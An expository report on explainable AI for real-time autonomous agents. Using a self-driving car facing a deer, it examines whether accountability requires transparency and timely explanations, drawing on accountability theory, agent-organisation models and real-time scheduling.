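# Transparency, timing and accountability in explainable AI for autonomous agents that act in real time

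## What the terms mean and where the claim about timing comes from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops ways to give people reasons for what automated systems do. In a familiar example, a program rejects a loan application and the applicant can wait a week to learn why. This pattern poorly suits cars, drones and other machines that act on their own in the physical world, because their actions may be over in a second or two. Some researchers therefore want to add timing to the conditions of accountability. In their view, nobody can properly answer for what such a machine did if its designers ignored timing.

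In *In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems*, Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that encounters a deer crossing a road beside a ravine. They write that braking promptly is necessary but not enough, and that if the car swerves into the ravine, it should do so after reasoning about the consequences and not from a reflex to avoid the deer.

The original scene has no numbers, but a few invented ones show how little time the car has to react. Suppose the car is doing 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, the deer appears 50 metres ahead, and full braking takes 7 metres per second off the speed every second. The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, which here is 625/14, or about 44.6 metres. The car covers the remaining 5.4 metres in 0.21 seconds, so it stops short of the deer only if the brake command comes within that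 time. If the same command comes after half a second, the car has 37.5 metres left to brake in and hits the deer at 10 metres a second (36 km/h).

People need different information about that half second, and they need it at different times. The passenger wants to know why the car threw her forward, and a few seconds' delay does her no harm. Alzetta and colleagues also imagine a semi-autonomous car that needs the driver's approval for an urgent decision, so the driver must get the reasons before the car acts. An accident investigator arrives days later. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE and lists five groups with different needs: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. For users, it suggests something like a button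 that answers the question "why did you just do that?" For investigators, it starts with a recording of the robot's surroundings, then adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs and commands, and then the reasons behind the main decisions. A certifier needs evidence before the car goes on sale, and an expert witness may need it years after the crash.

### The vocabulary

An *autonomous agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. A car is an autonomous agent when deciding whether to brake or swerve only if its software makes that choice without asking the driver first. Winfield and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include chatbots and programs that recommend loans.

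A *real-time system* is one whose correctness depends on both what the result is and when it arrives. In the example, a brake command that is correct at 0.2 seconds is wrong at half a second. Engineers distinguish between *hard deadlines* and *soft deadlines*. Missing a hard deadline, such as the one for the brake command, is a failure and may have severe consequences. Missing a soft deadline only lowers performance. A dashboard message telling the passenger about the deer is less useful after a minute than after three seconds, but a late message does not mean the system has failed. "Real time" in this sense is more about predictability than speed, so a system that must answer within an hour can also be a real-time system.

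There is much less agreement on the words for information and reasons. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, note that no universally applicable definition exists for systems that explain themselves. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why. The Alan Turing Institute, in *Transparency and Explainability*, counts interpretability as a part of transparency. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. Whether the car in the example is "transparent" therefore depends on the definition, so this report uses each word with one meaning from here on.

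*Transparency* means that information about a system and its decisions is available for inspection. The car is transparent to the investigator if it stores its camera images, speed and brake commands and she can get at them. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues use the term similarly in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, and warn that available information may still be of no use to the person looking at it. *Understandability* means that a given person can grasp, from what she sees, what the system did and why. An engineer may understand a log of forty thousand lines of numbers that means nothing to the passenger. It therefore makes little sense to call the car understandable without saying to whom.

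*Interpretability* is the narrower term here, and means that a suitably trained person can follow a model's own workings without a separate explanation. If a car brakes under a written rule about obstacles and stopping distances, an engineer can read the rule, but if the command comes from a neural network with millions of learned weights, she can read every weight and still not know why the car braked. *Explainability* means that the system, or a tool applied to it, can give reasons for its behaviour to a given audience, for instance by telling the passenger that an animal entered the lane and that the road had no safe shoulder.

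*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. If a car's network braked at a shadow on the tarmac and the passenger is told that it braked for a deer, the explanation is clear but false. Leue and colleagues require a related quality they call correctness, which means that the explanation can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context. They admit that a provably correct model of the context is a problem, because every such model idealises. A wet road at dusk with a deer on it is surely hard to model.

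Winfield and colleagues report that P7001 defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour and in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition already includes understandability and a good part of faithfulness. The claim that accountability needs transparency in this sense is therefore much stronger than the claim that it only needs the log to be available.

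*Accountability* means that an identified party must explain and justify an action to someone entitled to demand an account, and may face consequences. The definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Bovens, a scholar of public administration who had European Union officials in mind. He calls the first party the actor and the second the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement. If the actor cannot face consequences, Bovens holds, it is merely supplying information. In the example, the manufacturer has to tell a safety regulator why the car left the road, and the regulator can order a recall. The car itself cannot be accountable under this definition, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations.

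*Responsibility* means being in charge of a task or having caused an outcome. The driving software caused the swerve, and a garage may have been in charge of the brakes, but neither fact determines who must answer to the regulator. *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, 2019) makes the same distinction for groups of cooperating programs, using formal notation. A(x, y, r, u) states that x is accountable to y for u once the condition r holds. Let x be the manufacturer, y the regulator, r "the car has detected an obstacle" and u "the car stops in its lane". Once the car has detected an obstacle, the manufacturer must be able to show on request that it stopped or, if it ended up in the ravine, disclose the event that prevented the stop. The formula obliges x only to report on u, not to bring it about. Responsibility, written R(x,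 q), is a declaration by x that it accepts being in a position to cause q, and it carries no duty to report.

### Four moments

Leue and colleagues define the timing of an explanation by comparing the time of the explanation (t_E) with the time of the thing it explains (t_X). The explanation can come before, during or after. They also distinguish the situation in which the thing happens from the situation in which it is explained. In their example, a man tries to order a coffee from a smart machine, fails and gives up, and later learns from a message on his phone that the machine was cleaning itself.

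For the car a single time for the explanation is too coarse, because the software can finish an explanation well before anybody has read it. Four moments need separating:

- the action, when the brakes bite or the wheel turns;
- the production of the explanation, when the software or an analyst has put the reasons together;
- its reception, when a person has taken the reasons in;
- the later inquiry, when somebody entitled to an account asks for one.

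An explanation has to be produced before it can be received, but otherwise the order of events is fairly flexible. A car can announce a manoeuvre before making it. An analyst can produce the first explanation of a crash during the inquiry, months after the action, and the passenger may never receive one.

An *in-time explanation* is one that the system produces and delivers before a stated deadline. The deadline depends on the recipient and can fall after the action. A driver who must approve a swerve needs the explanation beforehand, while the deadline for a passenger might be ten seconds afterward. Even an explanation delivered on time may be missed if it appears on a screen while the driver is looking elsewhere. Explaining may also take several exchanges, with questions and follow-ups, and Alzetta and colleagues criticize existing methods for neglecting the time these take to converge.

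An *after-the-fact explanation* comes after the action ends and is based on records or analysis of the model. The term overlaps with the previous one, because the passenger's message at three seconds is both in time and after the fact.

Accountability in the strict sense takes place mostly in the inquiry. Bovens says that by nature it happens "after the fact", though he allows that it also serves prevention and anticipation. Baldoni and colleagues agree that accountability mechanisms always operate afterwards, but add that the prospect of a sanction can influence behaviour in advance. The inquiry still depends on information from the earlier moments. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by Olsen (2015) under which accountability begins with establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. For a choice that took a fifth of a second, many of those facts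 are available only if the car recorded them as it acted.

### The claim and its context

Each of the three technologies that Alzetta and colleagues consider lacks something that the deer example requires. People cannot easily see how machine-learning systems such as neural networks arrive at an output, and the authors consider this opacity no longer socially acceptable. Classical real-time software meets its deadlines reliably, but only where its designers can predict the environment and how the system will interact with it. It behaves in predetermined ways and does no "explicit reasoning" that it could use to explain its behavior. The third technology, agents built to reason and explain, does not take timing into account.

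The authors' preferred reasoning agent is the *BDI agent*, which its programmers equip with explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. A BDI car might have the belief that an animal is in the lane and that the ground falls away on the right, the goal of keeping everyone unhurt, and the intention to brake hard without turning the wheel. Its decisions are easy to explain because the chain from belief to intention is already readable. Most platforms for running such agents, however, work on a best-effort basis, choosing the next task without using its computing time or deadline. Calvaresi, who also co-wrote the later paper, had already objected in *Real-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) that agent systems reason "about time" but cannot act "in time".

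On this analysis, a car that is sure to send the brake command within 0.21 seconds cannot give a reason for it, while a car that can give a reason may send the command late. The authors propose combining guaranteed timing with explanation in a BDI agent with a real-time scheduler that adjusts the detail of its explanations to the time available. The worry about speed has since spread beyond cars and drones. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond.

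The claim about accountability comes in a passage on the advantages of such agents. After remarking that transparency and understandability are the usual reasons for wanting explainable AI, Alzetta and colleagues write that system accountability "cannot be achieved regardless of transparency and time". Here "regardless of" must mean "without regard to", though the phrase could literally mean that accountability is out of reach however transparent and punctual the system is. The sentences just before it suggest that reasoning about time, and in time, may be key to letting systems express their reasons and limits to users. The next sentence begins with "Conversely" and states that a system cannot perform predictably in the real world, because human interaction is bound up with time. This only makes sense with an unstated condition such as "if it ignores time". The whole paper also recommends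 building systems that attend to both transparency and time.

With that repair, the claim states a necessary condition. Let A stand for accountability, T for transparency and C for consideration of timing. The literal reading is "not A, whatever T and C may be", and the intended one is "A only if both T and C". The intended reading does not imply that a car that is transparent and takes timing into account makes anyone accountable.

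Few people who write standards would dispute the part about transparency. According to NIST, accountability presupposes transparency, and Winfield and colleagues call accountability impossible without it. Bovens also treats open information as a very important prerequisite, but he insists that it does not amount to accountability, because information can be open without anyone in particular scrutinising it. Alzetta and colleagues add a requirement about time, but their wording is loose. "Time" could mean that the car must act by its deadline, that its explanation must arrive by a deadline, or only that the record must show when each thing happened. A car could meet the last of these demands with a cheap recorder and an accurate clock, and still be unable to explain anything while it drives.

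"System accountability" is also a loose term. Alzetta and colleagues cite Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) for it. That work, *Accountability and Responsibility in Agent Organizations*, is about distributing responsibilities, and the control that goes with them, among agents that share a goal. In the same group's 2019 formula, x and y are normally programs, and the conditions r and u express the order of events, which is less specific than a deadline in milliseconds. One program reporting a fault to another is useful in a fleet of drones, but it is very different from a manufacturer facing a regulator. Alzetta and colleagues seem to want both, since their example of drones on a search-and-rescue mission mentions identifying each drone's responsibility and also holding the parties involved to account. The claim about timing matters most when "accountability" is meant in Bovens's sense,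 because then somebody can face consequences.

This is a position paper with a research agenda, which appeared in 2020 at EXTRAAMAS, a workshop on explainable and transparent agents held alongside a larger conference on multi-agent systems. The authors describe their work as a preliminary analysis. Their road map has four phases, from a first formal model to a prototype, which was still to come. They did not build a system, time any explanations or test anyone's understanding. For validation, they suggest steps such as comparing the future system's speed with that of existing agent platforms, and they note that there are no significant earlier results to compare it with. The lack of testing doesn't count against the claim, but support for it has to come from elsewhere.

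### What could count as evidence

One good counterexample would refute a claim that there is no accountability without attention to timing. In such a case, a machine would act fast and an identified party would give a full account, take questions and face consequences, although nobody had attended to timing in the relevant sense. Conceptual argument can help find such cases and can show whether the claim follows from the meanings of its terms. It might show, for instance, that retrospective accountability requires accurate time stamps but not speed. Argument alone cannot establish how often bad timing hinders accountability in practice.

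Formal models and simulations can show whether an agent can act and explain within its deadlines, and how much this interferes with its other tasks. Even a complete success would not establish the link to accountability, because no regulator oversees a simulated agent. Measurements of computing time show whether a method can produce explanations fast enough. If a method needs two seconds to explain a braking decision and the brake command is due in 0.21 seconds, the explanation cannot come before the command on that hardware. Such findings go out of date as hardware improves, and they are of little use unless someone also checks that the quick explanations are faithful.

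Experiments with people provide evidence about reception, including how long a driver needs to understand a reason and whether she then acts better because of it. A computer's timings cannot show this. The experiments are less useful for studying accountability, because a person can understand a car without being able to hold its maker to account, and most participants in a driving simulator can demonstrate only that understanding.

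Incident investigations come nearest to a direct test, because they involve a real forum and real consequences. If investigators could not establish who had to answer for a crash because the log had gaps or its clocks were out of sync, that would support the claim, and a case they resolved without reliable timing data would count against it. But investigations usually follow bad outcomes, and no one can rerun a crash with a better recorder. Laws and standards show what lawmakers and engineers require, including how finely a machine must record and how soon its operator must report. A statutory deadline is good evidence that timing is part of accountability as the authorities practise it, but much weaker evidence that accountability would fail without the deadline.

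## Conceptual arguments: whether accountability needs transparency, understanding and timing

Writers on AI policy often connect explainability to accountability through a series of other concepts. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats explainability as part of transparency, which contributes to traceability and auditability, and through them to accountability. *Traceability* is the ability to find out where something came from, such as the factors behind a decision. *Auditability* is the ability of an outsider to evaluate a system thoroughly, which requires finding the relevant information. Both generally require logs, which a program writes immediately before or after it acts.

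The car in the ravine shows how the chain should work. The manufacturer hands over the camera images and commands, which makes the car transparent. An investigator traces the turn of the wheel back to the image in which the software detected an obstacle, and checks whether the software followed the manufacturer's own safety rules. The regulator can then use her findings to ask the manufacturer why it sold a car that drives off the road to avoid a deer.

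The chain is convincing here, but Beaudouin and colleagues claim only that each element contributes to the next. To conclude that accountability is impossible without transparency, one would have to show that it depends on transparency in every case. Writers also disagree about which terms include the others. Beaudouin and colleagues mention some who treat transparency as part of explainability, while the European Commission treats explainability and traceability as parts of transparency. Beaudouin and colleagues consider these differences unimportant, which is fair for most purposes. But if explanations count as part of transparency, someone who has shown only that accountability needs logs can seem to have shown that it needs explanations too.

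### Testing the links

Beaudouin and colleagues accept that a person may have information without understanding it. They describe a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. Engineers who want to know why need a detailed record of the car's whole decision-making process. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can intervene. The full record would overwhelm her, and a warning light would not tell the engineers enough to repair the car.

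Woodgate and colleagues distinguish transparency from interpretability. In their terms, the car's behaviour is transparent to the passenger to the degree that she can observe the log. It is interpretable to the extent that the log reduces her uncertainty about the behaviour or improves her predictions of it. A passenger who scrolls through the whole log can observe everything in it, but may still be no better at predicting what the car will do at the next obstacle. Interpretability in this sense is close to understandability, because it depends on the observer. One could measure it by asking the passenger to predict the car's behaviour with and without the log.

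People can also understand what happened without anyone having to answer for it. Suppose the investigator publishes a clear explanation that the car mistook a shadow for a deer, and that the manufacturer had seen the same fault in tests. If the manufacturer has since gone out of business, or if no authority in that country has power over driving software, there may be nobody who can be held to account. Beaudouin and colleagues quote a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which accountability means being able to place responsibility for a system's proper functioning on the appropriate organisations or individuals. An explanation can help identify them, but a law or contract is needed to give them a duty.

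The third possibility is that someone is held accountable although nobody has explained anything. Under *strict liability*, a court can make a party pay for harm without proof that it was careless. If the passenger breaks her arm in the ravine, the manufacturer may owe her money because the car was defective, however careful its engineers were. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, mention makers of self-driving cars that have gone further and voluntarily pledged to take responsibility for any accident their cars cause. Such a company could pay every claim without examining the software.

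Whether this refutes the chain depends on the definition of accountability. In Bovens's sense, a manufacturer that pays without explanation is liable but has not given an account, so the chain survives. But if "accountability" already includes having to explain oneself, then it is true almost by definition that accountability needs some information about the action. The open questions are how much information is needed, for whom, and by when.

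Strict liability can also require accurate timing without requiring an explanation. If a semi-autonomous car hands control back to its driver shortly before a crash, who pays may depend on whether the software or the driver was in charge at a particular moment. To settle that, a court needs a reliable clock and a record of the handover, but it may not need to know why the software acted as it did.

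### How timing entered the discussion

Researchers who built agents that explain themselves did not, at first, think much about deadlines or accountability. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviews work on such agents from 2008 to 2018. It covers 62 papers, selected from 303, and sorts them by their reasons for wanting explanations. Many papers had more than one reason.

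| Motive for explanation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 28 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Collaboration | 16 |
| Communicating the agent's intentions | 12 |
| Control | 8 |
| Education | 4 |
| Debugging | 3 |

Neither timing nor accountability is on the list of reasons for wanting explanations. The absence of accountability is more telling, because accountability is a good reason to want an explanation, while a deadline is only a constraint on one. Still, some of the papers filed under transparency or control may have been concerned with accountability. Anjomshoae and colleagues also gathered the challenges that the papers named for future work. Communicating the explanations came first with 29 per cent, followed by evaluation with 20 per cent and problems with the underlying AI with 19 per cent. Timing would have fitted well here, but it has no category of its own, and any mention of it would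 be in the 6 per cent marked "others".

The search terms may have contributed to this result. They combined words such as "agent", "robot" and "explain" with words like "transparency" and "intention", and none concerned deadlines or real-time systems. The review is therefore good evidence of what explanation researchers wanted, but poor evidence of what real-time systems engineers thought.

Two of the review's four authors, Najjar and Calvaresi, later co-wrote the 2020 paper that contains the claim about timing. Alzetta and colleagues cite the review for their remark that transparency and understandability are the main reasons for wanting explainable AI, but the main reasons in the review are transparency and trust. The slip is small, since the review describes transparency as explaining a system's inner workings to the user, which is close to understandability. The review does not support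 the claim about accountability, which comes a few sentences later in the 2020 paper.

By 2026 some definitions included timing as a separate requirement. Leue and colleagues list nine requirements for a system that explains itself, including that an explanation "should be adaptable in its timing", whether before, during or after the event. Timing only *should* be adaptable, whereas explanations *must* be understandable and correct. The requirement also sets no deadline, so a car that can explain a manoeuvre at any of the three points would seem to meet it even if the driver never got the explanation soon enough to use it.

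Leue and colleagues justify the requirement by arguing that timing influences how quickly, how well and how completely somebody understands. They give two examples involving a traffic management system at a city junction, though neither is about holding anyone to account. In the first, the system tells Alice, who is on her way to work in an autonomous car, about roadworks on her usual route before she notices the problem. In the second, Bob is driving an emergency vehicle and cannot see what is happening at the junction ahead, so he asks for a fast, reliable explanation of how to get through. Leue and colleagues conclude from these cases that a system must be able to adapt its timing to the person while it is running.

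Woodgate and colleagues treat time as one of four dimensions of all three concepts, along with the observer's standpoint, the system's workings and the people or agents involved. They ask whether the thing to be understood lies in the past, present or future, and whether the understanding has to keep up with a changing system. After a year of working with the same robot, a person predicts it better than she did on her first day and may need fewer explanations. Woodgate and colleagues also distinguish the time it takes to convey an explanation from the time the recipient has available to understand it. A simple explanation is better for someone who has to decide quickly, though people with more time may prefer an exhaustive one.

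However, their wording on the need for timely explanations follows the 2020 paper almost phrase for phrase, so it is hardly independent support. They say that transparency should serve accountability and that audits help to determine which agents are responsible for an outcome, but they do not argue that accountability needs timely explanations. Both sets of definitions connect timing with *understanding*. A link to accountability would also require that the person who demands an account must understand the action while it is happening, which none of these authors claims.

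### Accounts between machines

Alzetta and colleagues cite *Accountability and Responsibility in Agent Organizations* for "system accountability". Later papers by largely the same group that wrote the cited paper show clearly who reports to whom.

*Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) starts with an agent that fails to deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Punishing the agent is pointless, because it did what it could. It is more useful for the agent to report the tree to another agent that can deal with it. Accountability in this sense is a way to make a system robust, so that it keeps working acceptably when something unexpected happens. This approach is modelled on the accountability framework of the United Nations Development Programme, which managers use to monitor and improve the organisation's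 performance.

In their accountability agreement, AA(x, y, r, u), agent x answers to agent y for the process u once the condition r holds. The group's 2019 formula has the same four terms. Accountability has a *normative dimension*, the right to ask and the duty to answer, and a *structural dimension*, x's ability to answer. To be able to answer, x needs control over the process and awareness of the situation, if necessary through reports from other agents. An account is a sequence of events relevant to u.

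In the paper's logic for ordering events, a · b means that a must happen before b, with any amount of time between them. As events occur, the system crosses them off. If all of them happen in a permitted order, ⊤ remains, which means the process is complete. If something happens that makes completion impossible, 0 remains, and the account is then evidence of a failure.

In the deer example, the logic does not by itself capture how long the car takes to brake. Suppose the process is detect · brake. When the car detects the deer, (detect · brake)/detect leaves "brake", and when it brakes, brake/brake leaves ⊤. The result is the same whether the command to brake comes 0.2 or 0.5 seconds after detection, although in the second case the car hits the deer. To represent the difference, a designer has to add something to the process, such as a timer event called "limit" that goes off 0.21 seconds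 after detection. The process is then detect · brake · limit. If the timer goes off before the car brakes, (brake · limit)/limit leaves 0, which indicates that something went wrong.

The four terms of the agreement also do not include a deadline for x's reply. Once events have made the condition r impossible, y loses the right to ask, but this too depends on what has happened and not on how long it took.

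*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) takes its examples from a factory cell in which five robots forge metal plates (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). When a delivery is late, the robot that loads the press requests the number of remaining plates from the feed belt. In the sample program, the robot slows production to 70 per cent of normal speed if at least five plates remain, slows it to 30 per cent if two to four remain, and stops if there is one or none.

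In another example, a person walks up to the press, which senses her and slows down. The loading robot asks the press why, and receives a code and the person's coordinates. If she is too close, the robot triggers an emergency stop. The explanation has to arrive before the robot acts, and if it is late, somebody could lose a hand. Yet the paper's template specifies when the robot may ask, what the press must report and what should happen next, but sets no time limit for the reply.

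Baldoni and colleagues say that associating accountability with blame gives only a partial view of it. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it weakens the inference in the 2020 paper. The factory example can support the claim that machines which depend on one another's reports need them in time for the system to recover from a failure. It does not show that a labour inspector needs an explanation within milliseconds to hold the factory's owner to account for an injury. The inspector has weeks, and she would need more than a slowdown code with two coordinates. An argument is invalid if "accountability" refers to the robots' reports in its premise and to the owner's duty in its conclusion.

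The two can be connected. In this model every account goes back, through any number of intermediate reports, to the agent that was in charge of the task. If the factory stored these messages, the inspector could follow them to the robot that failed, and from there to the company that built or maintained it. Alzetta and colleagues seem to intend something similar when they want to trace a failed rescue mission to a particular drone. But for this the inspector needs a stored record in the right order. The model does not cover the last step, from a robot to a company that can face consequences.

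### Explanations that move the blame

Lima and colleagues ask whether explanations can harm accountability. They agree that the responsible use of decision-making algorithms requires explainable systems, but doubt that explanations given after a decision will help people identify the humans behind it. Their cases come from medicine, hiring and lending, and they call everyone subject to an algorithm's decision a "patient", including job applicants and borrowers.

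Lima and colleagues start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons on which somebody acted. A program that gives reasons for rejecting a borrower therefore looks like something one could blame. People already blame algorithms. In one experiment the paper cites, participants blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and colleagues infer that a system which explains itself may seem more intentional and more capable, attract more blame, and so draw attention away from its developers.

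The argument about patients concerns control. Some explanations tell a rejected borrower what would have changed the result, such as more collateral. Supporters want these explanations to help people contest a decision or do better next time. Lima and colleagues reply that they make the borrower appear to have had some control over the outcome, and hence some responsibility for it, even though telling her she needed more collateral does not give her the collateral. An explanation can also create a false sense of understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that highlighting the part of an image a network relied on does not show what the network did with that part.

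Since designers choose what an explanation contains, they can use both effects to direct attention to the algorithm or to the patient. Users, such as a hospital or an employer running the system, play a smaller part in the argument. Lima and colleagues say that users can shift responsibility to patients in the same way, but may also absorb responsibility from the designers because they are closest to the harm.

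The driver of a semi-autonomous car is both user and patient, and she is particularly exposed. The car might show her the message "Deer ahead, no safe shoulder, approve braking?" with 0.21 seconds to go. The explanation is in time by the system's clock, but she cannot read it and respond. The manufacturer can later produce a log showing that she was informed and did nothing, so the explanation has made it harder to identify the responsible party. A driver's approval counts only if the deadline leaves her enough time to read and decide.

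Lima and colleagues consider several replies. One is that blame is only a part of moral responsibility. They answer that another part, answerability, is the ability to cite one's reasons, which a system that explains itself seems to have. A more damaging reply is that courts could ignore public opinion and hold the developers responsible. Lima and colleagues respond that laws that depart far from ordinary moral judgement can remain unfamiliar to the people they govern, may slow the adoption of useful technology, and are hard to maintain when politicians listen to voters. They may be right about the politics. But in responding this way they concede that the harm is avoidable, because a regulator with clear powers can hold the manufacturer to account even if every passenger blames the car.

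Designers could also accept responsibility voluntarily. Lima and colleagues would welcome this but do not expect designers to go far enough, and they call for binding regulation.

The empirical part of the argument is its weakest. The experiments that Lima and colleagues cite show that people blame algorithms, and that reasons and intentions affect blame in general. They infer from this that explanations shift blame from the developer to the machine, but they do not test that claim themselves. Blaming the machine more also need not mean blaming the developer less, since a passenger can be furious with both the car and its maker. Their recommendations still call for transparency and understanding. They prefer models that people can follow directly to explanations added afterwards, and they want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them and to keep records from the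 first decision to build a system through to its audits. The argument thus counts against the idea that explanations are enough for accountability, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

### The claim in steps

The following is a reconstruction of the argument that Alzetta and colleagues' text suggests, since they do not set it out step by step. The first premise is Bovens's definition.

1. A party is accountable for an action only if it can explain and justify that action to a forum that can impose consequences.
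2. It can do so only if there is information about what the agent perceived, what it did and why.
3. A real-time agent completes its action too quickly for people to observe it closely or ask questions.
4. The forum can get the information in premise 2 only if the agent produces and delivers an explanation before a deadline set by the action.
5. Therefore nobody is accountable for such an action without an in-time explanation.

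This is the *strong reading*. The argument is valid, and premise 3 is true of cars and drones in an emergency. Nearly everything depends on premise 4. The *weak reading* replaces it with two more modest premises:

- 4a. The information in premise 2 survives only if something records it as the action happens, with times accurate enough to put the events in order.
- 4b. The forum can question the party and impose consequences only if the answer comes while it is still possible to do so.

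The conclusion is then that nobody is accountable without timely records and a timely answer.

Alzetta and colleagues give grounds for both readings. They worry throughout about when an explanation is produced and delivered, and they want an explainable system always to provide at least a basic motivation for its decisions, which suggests the strong reading. But tracing a failure to one drone in a team requires only the weak one.

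To test premise 4, suppose a car cannot explain itself but has a recorder, of a kind some rules now require, that stores images, speed and commands with accurate times. The car hits the deer, and the passenger never learns why. Weeks later an investigator finds that the software detected the animal 50 metres away and sent the brake command half a second later. When she asks the manufacturer about the delay, its engineers establish that the software was loading a map at that moment and admit that they never tested the two tasks together. The regulator orders a recall. An identified party has explained itself, answered questions and faced consequences, although the only explanation came after the event. Premise 4 is therefore false, and the strong reading fails as a general claim.

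A defender could object that a recorder preserves what the car did but not why. If a neural network chose to swerve, the log may contain the image and the command but nothing that explains how one led to the other. Engineers can, however, feed the stored image into a stored copy of the network to see how it reacts. This fails if the manufacturer kept no copy, or if the network has kept learning since the accident. A BDI agent may likewise have discarded the beliefs on which it acted. In all these cases, some of the reasons must be stored at the time of the action or soon after. But an agent can store its reasons without putting them into words for anyone, and nobody has to receive them before a deadline. The objection is therefore a good argument for better records, but not for premise 4.

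The strong reading does hold for a person who must approve the agent's decision. A driver who must approve a swerve cannot justify her approval by reasons that reached her afterwards, so she is accountable for it only if the explanation came early enough for her to use. If it came too late, the manufacturer must still answer for the accident and explain why the car required her approval but gave her the reasons too late.

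In-time explanations can be valuable for reasons other than accountability. Alzetta and colleagues imagine a system that guides people through physical rehabilitation at home, without medical staff watching. A patient who learns at once why a movement was wrong can correct it, whereas an explanation the next morning may come after she has hurt herself. This case supports explaining quickly for safety, but it would support the claim about accountability only if the delay also prevented somebody from answering for her injury.

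The weak reading is harder to refute, but premise 4a needs some care about where the record comes from, because an investigator can sometimes work out the timing without the car's recorder. Suppose the recorder was broken, but tyre marks begin 37.5 metres before the point of impact and the damage suggests that the car hit the deer at 10 metres a second. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the speed before braking was the square root of 10² + 2 × 7 × 37.5, which is 25 metres a second. If a witness can say that the deer stepped out when the car was 50 metres away, the car travelled 12.5 metres before it braked, which took half a second.

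Even with this evidence, the investigator cannot tell whether the camera detected the deer late or the software took too long to decide. If different companies made the camera and the software, she needs to know which it was. The tyre marks may be enough to hold the car's manufacturer accountable for the whole vehicle, but not to decide between its suppliers. How precise a record must be therefore depends on the question and on how many parties might be accountable. Records from two drones may need to be accurate to a small fraction of a second. If drone A logs a turn at 10.00 seconds and drone B logs one at 10.15, and their clocks may disagree by 0.2 seconds, either could have turned first.

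Beaudouin and colleagues count creating and storing decision logs among the costs of explanation, and hold that explanations are socially useful only when their benefits exceed their costs. On that view, a lawnmower need not keep the same records as a car, even if this leaves an occasional dispute about a lawnmower unresolved.

Time also matters to the content of an account. Alzetta and colleagues give the example of an agent that explains that it could not complete plan A safely and so made an emergency switch to plan B. To judge whether a car was right to swerve into a ravine, a regulator has to know how long the software had to look for something better. Swerving would be inexcusable if it had four seconds, but may have been the best option it could find in a fifth of a second. An account that gives the reasons but omits the time available would leave out part of the justification, even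 if it arrived promptly.

Premise 4b is vaguer, because whether an answer comes too late depends on the forum. A recorder that overwrites its memory after thirty days is useless to an authority that first asks after sixty. A court may accept an account two years after the crash if the evidence and the company still exist. If ten thousand cars with the same software are still on the road, a regulator deciding on a recall needs the account much sooner.

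## Formal models and simulations: agents that schedule their explanations

Explanations have firm deadlines when a driver must approve a swerve or a patient might repeat a harmful movement. The software that generates them often shares a processor with the software that steers or monitors, so explaining leaves less processor time for other work. Real-time systems researchers have studied this competition for processor time since the 1970s, and their methods can show in advance whether a machine will meet all its deadlines.

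### Deadlines on a shared processor

Real-time software consists of tasks that run repeatedly, and engineers call each run a job. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* describes a job by its arrival time, the computing time it needs and its deadline. A *periodic* task starts a job at fixed intervals, as when a car processes a camera image every 100 milliseconds. A *sporadic* task starts jobs irregularly, but with a minimum gap between them. An *aperiodic* task can start a job at any time. A passenger's requests for explanations are aperiodic, because she can press the "why did you just do that?" button three times in a second. If the software ignores any press within a second of the last one it accepted, the requests it handles become sporadic.

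The *worst-case execution time* of a task is the longest that any of its jobs can take on the given hardware. If image processing usually takes 12 milliseconds but takes 30 on a crowded street, a designer who wants a guarantee must plan for 30. Engineers find this time by analysing the code, or estimate it from many measured runs, which may not include the worst case.

*Earliest Deadline First* (EDF) is a rule for choosing what to run next. The processor always works on the job with the nearest deadline, and interrupts it if a job with a nearer one arrives. Let C be a task's worst-case execution time and P its period, or its minimum gap if it is sporadic. For independent tasks that the processor can interrupt, running on one processor with deadlines equal to their periods, EDF meets every deadline if and only if

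C₁/P₁ + C₂/P₂ + … + Cₙ/Pₙ ≤ 1.

Each fraction is the share of the processor's time that a task may need. If the shares add up to more than 1, the tasks need more time than the processor has, and no other scheduling rule could complete them all on time.

The test is less exact when a deadline is shorter than the period. The designer can then divide C by the deadline instead, but a total above 1 no longer proves that a task will be late. The Linux kernel documentation gives an example with two tasks. One needs 50 milliseconds in every 100 and must finish within 50, and the other needs 10 milliseconds in every 100. The total is 1.1, but both tasks are on time because the first finishes at 50 milliseconds and the second at 60.

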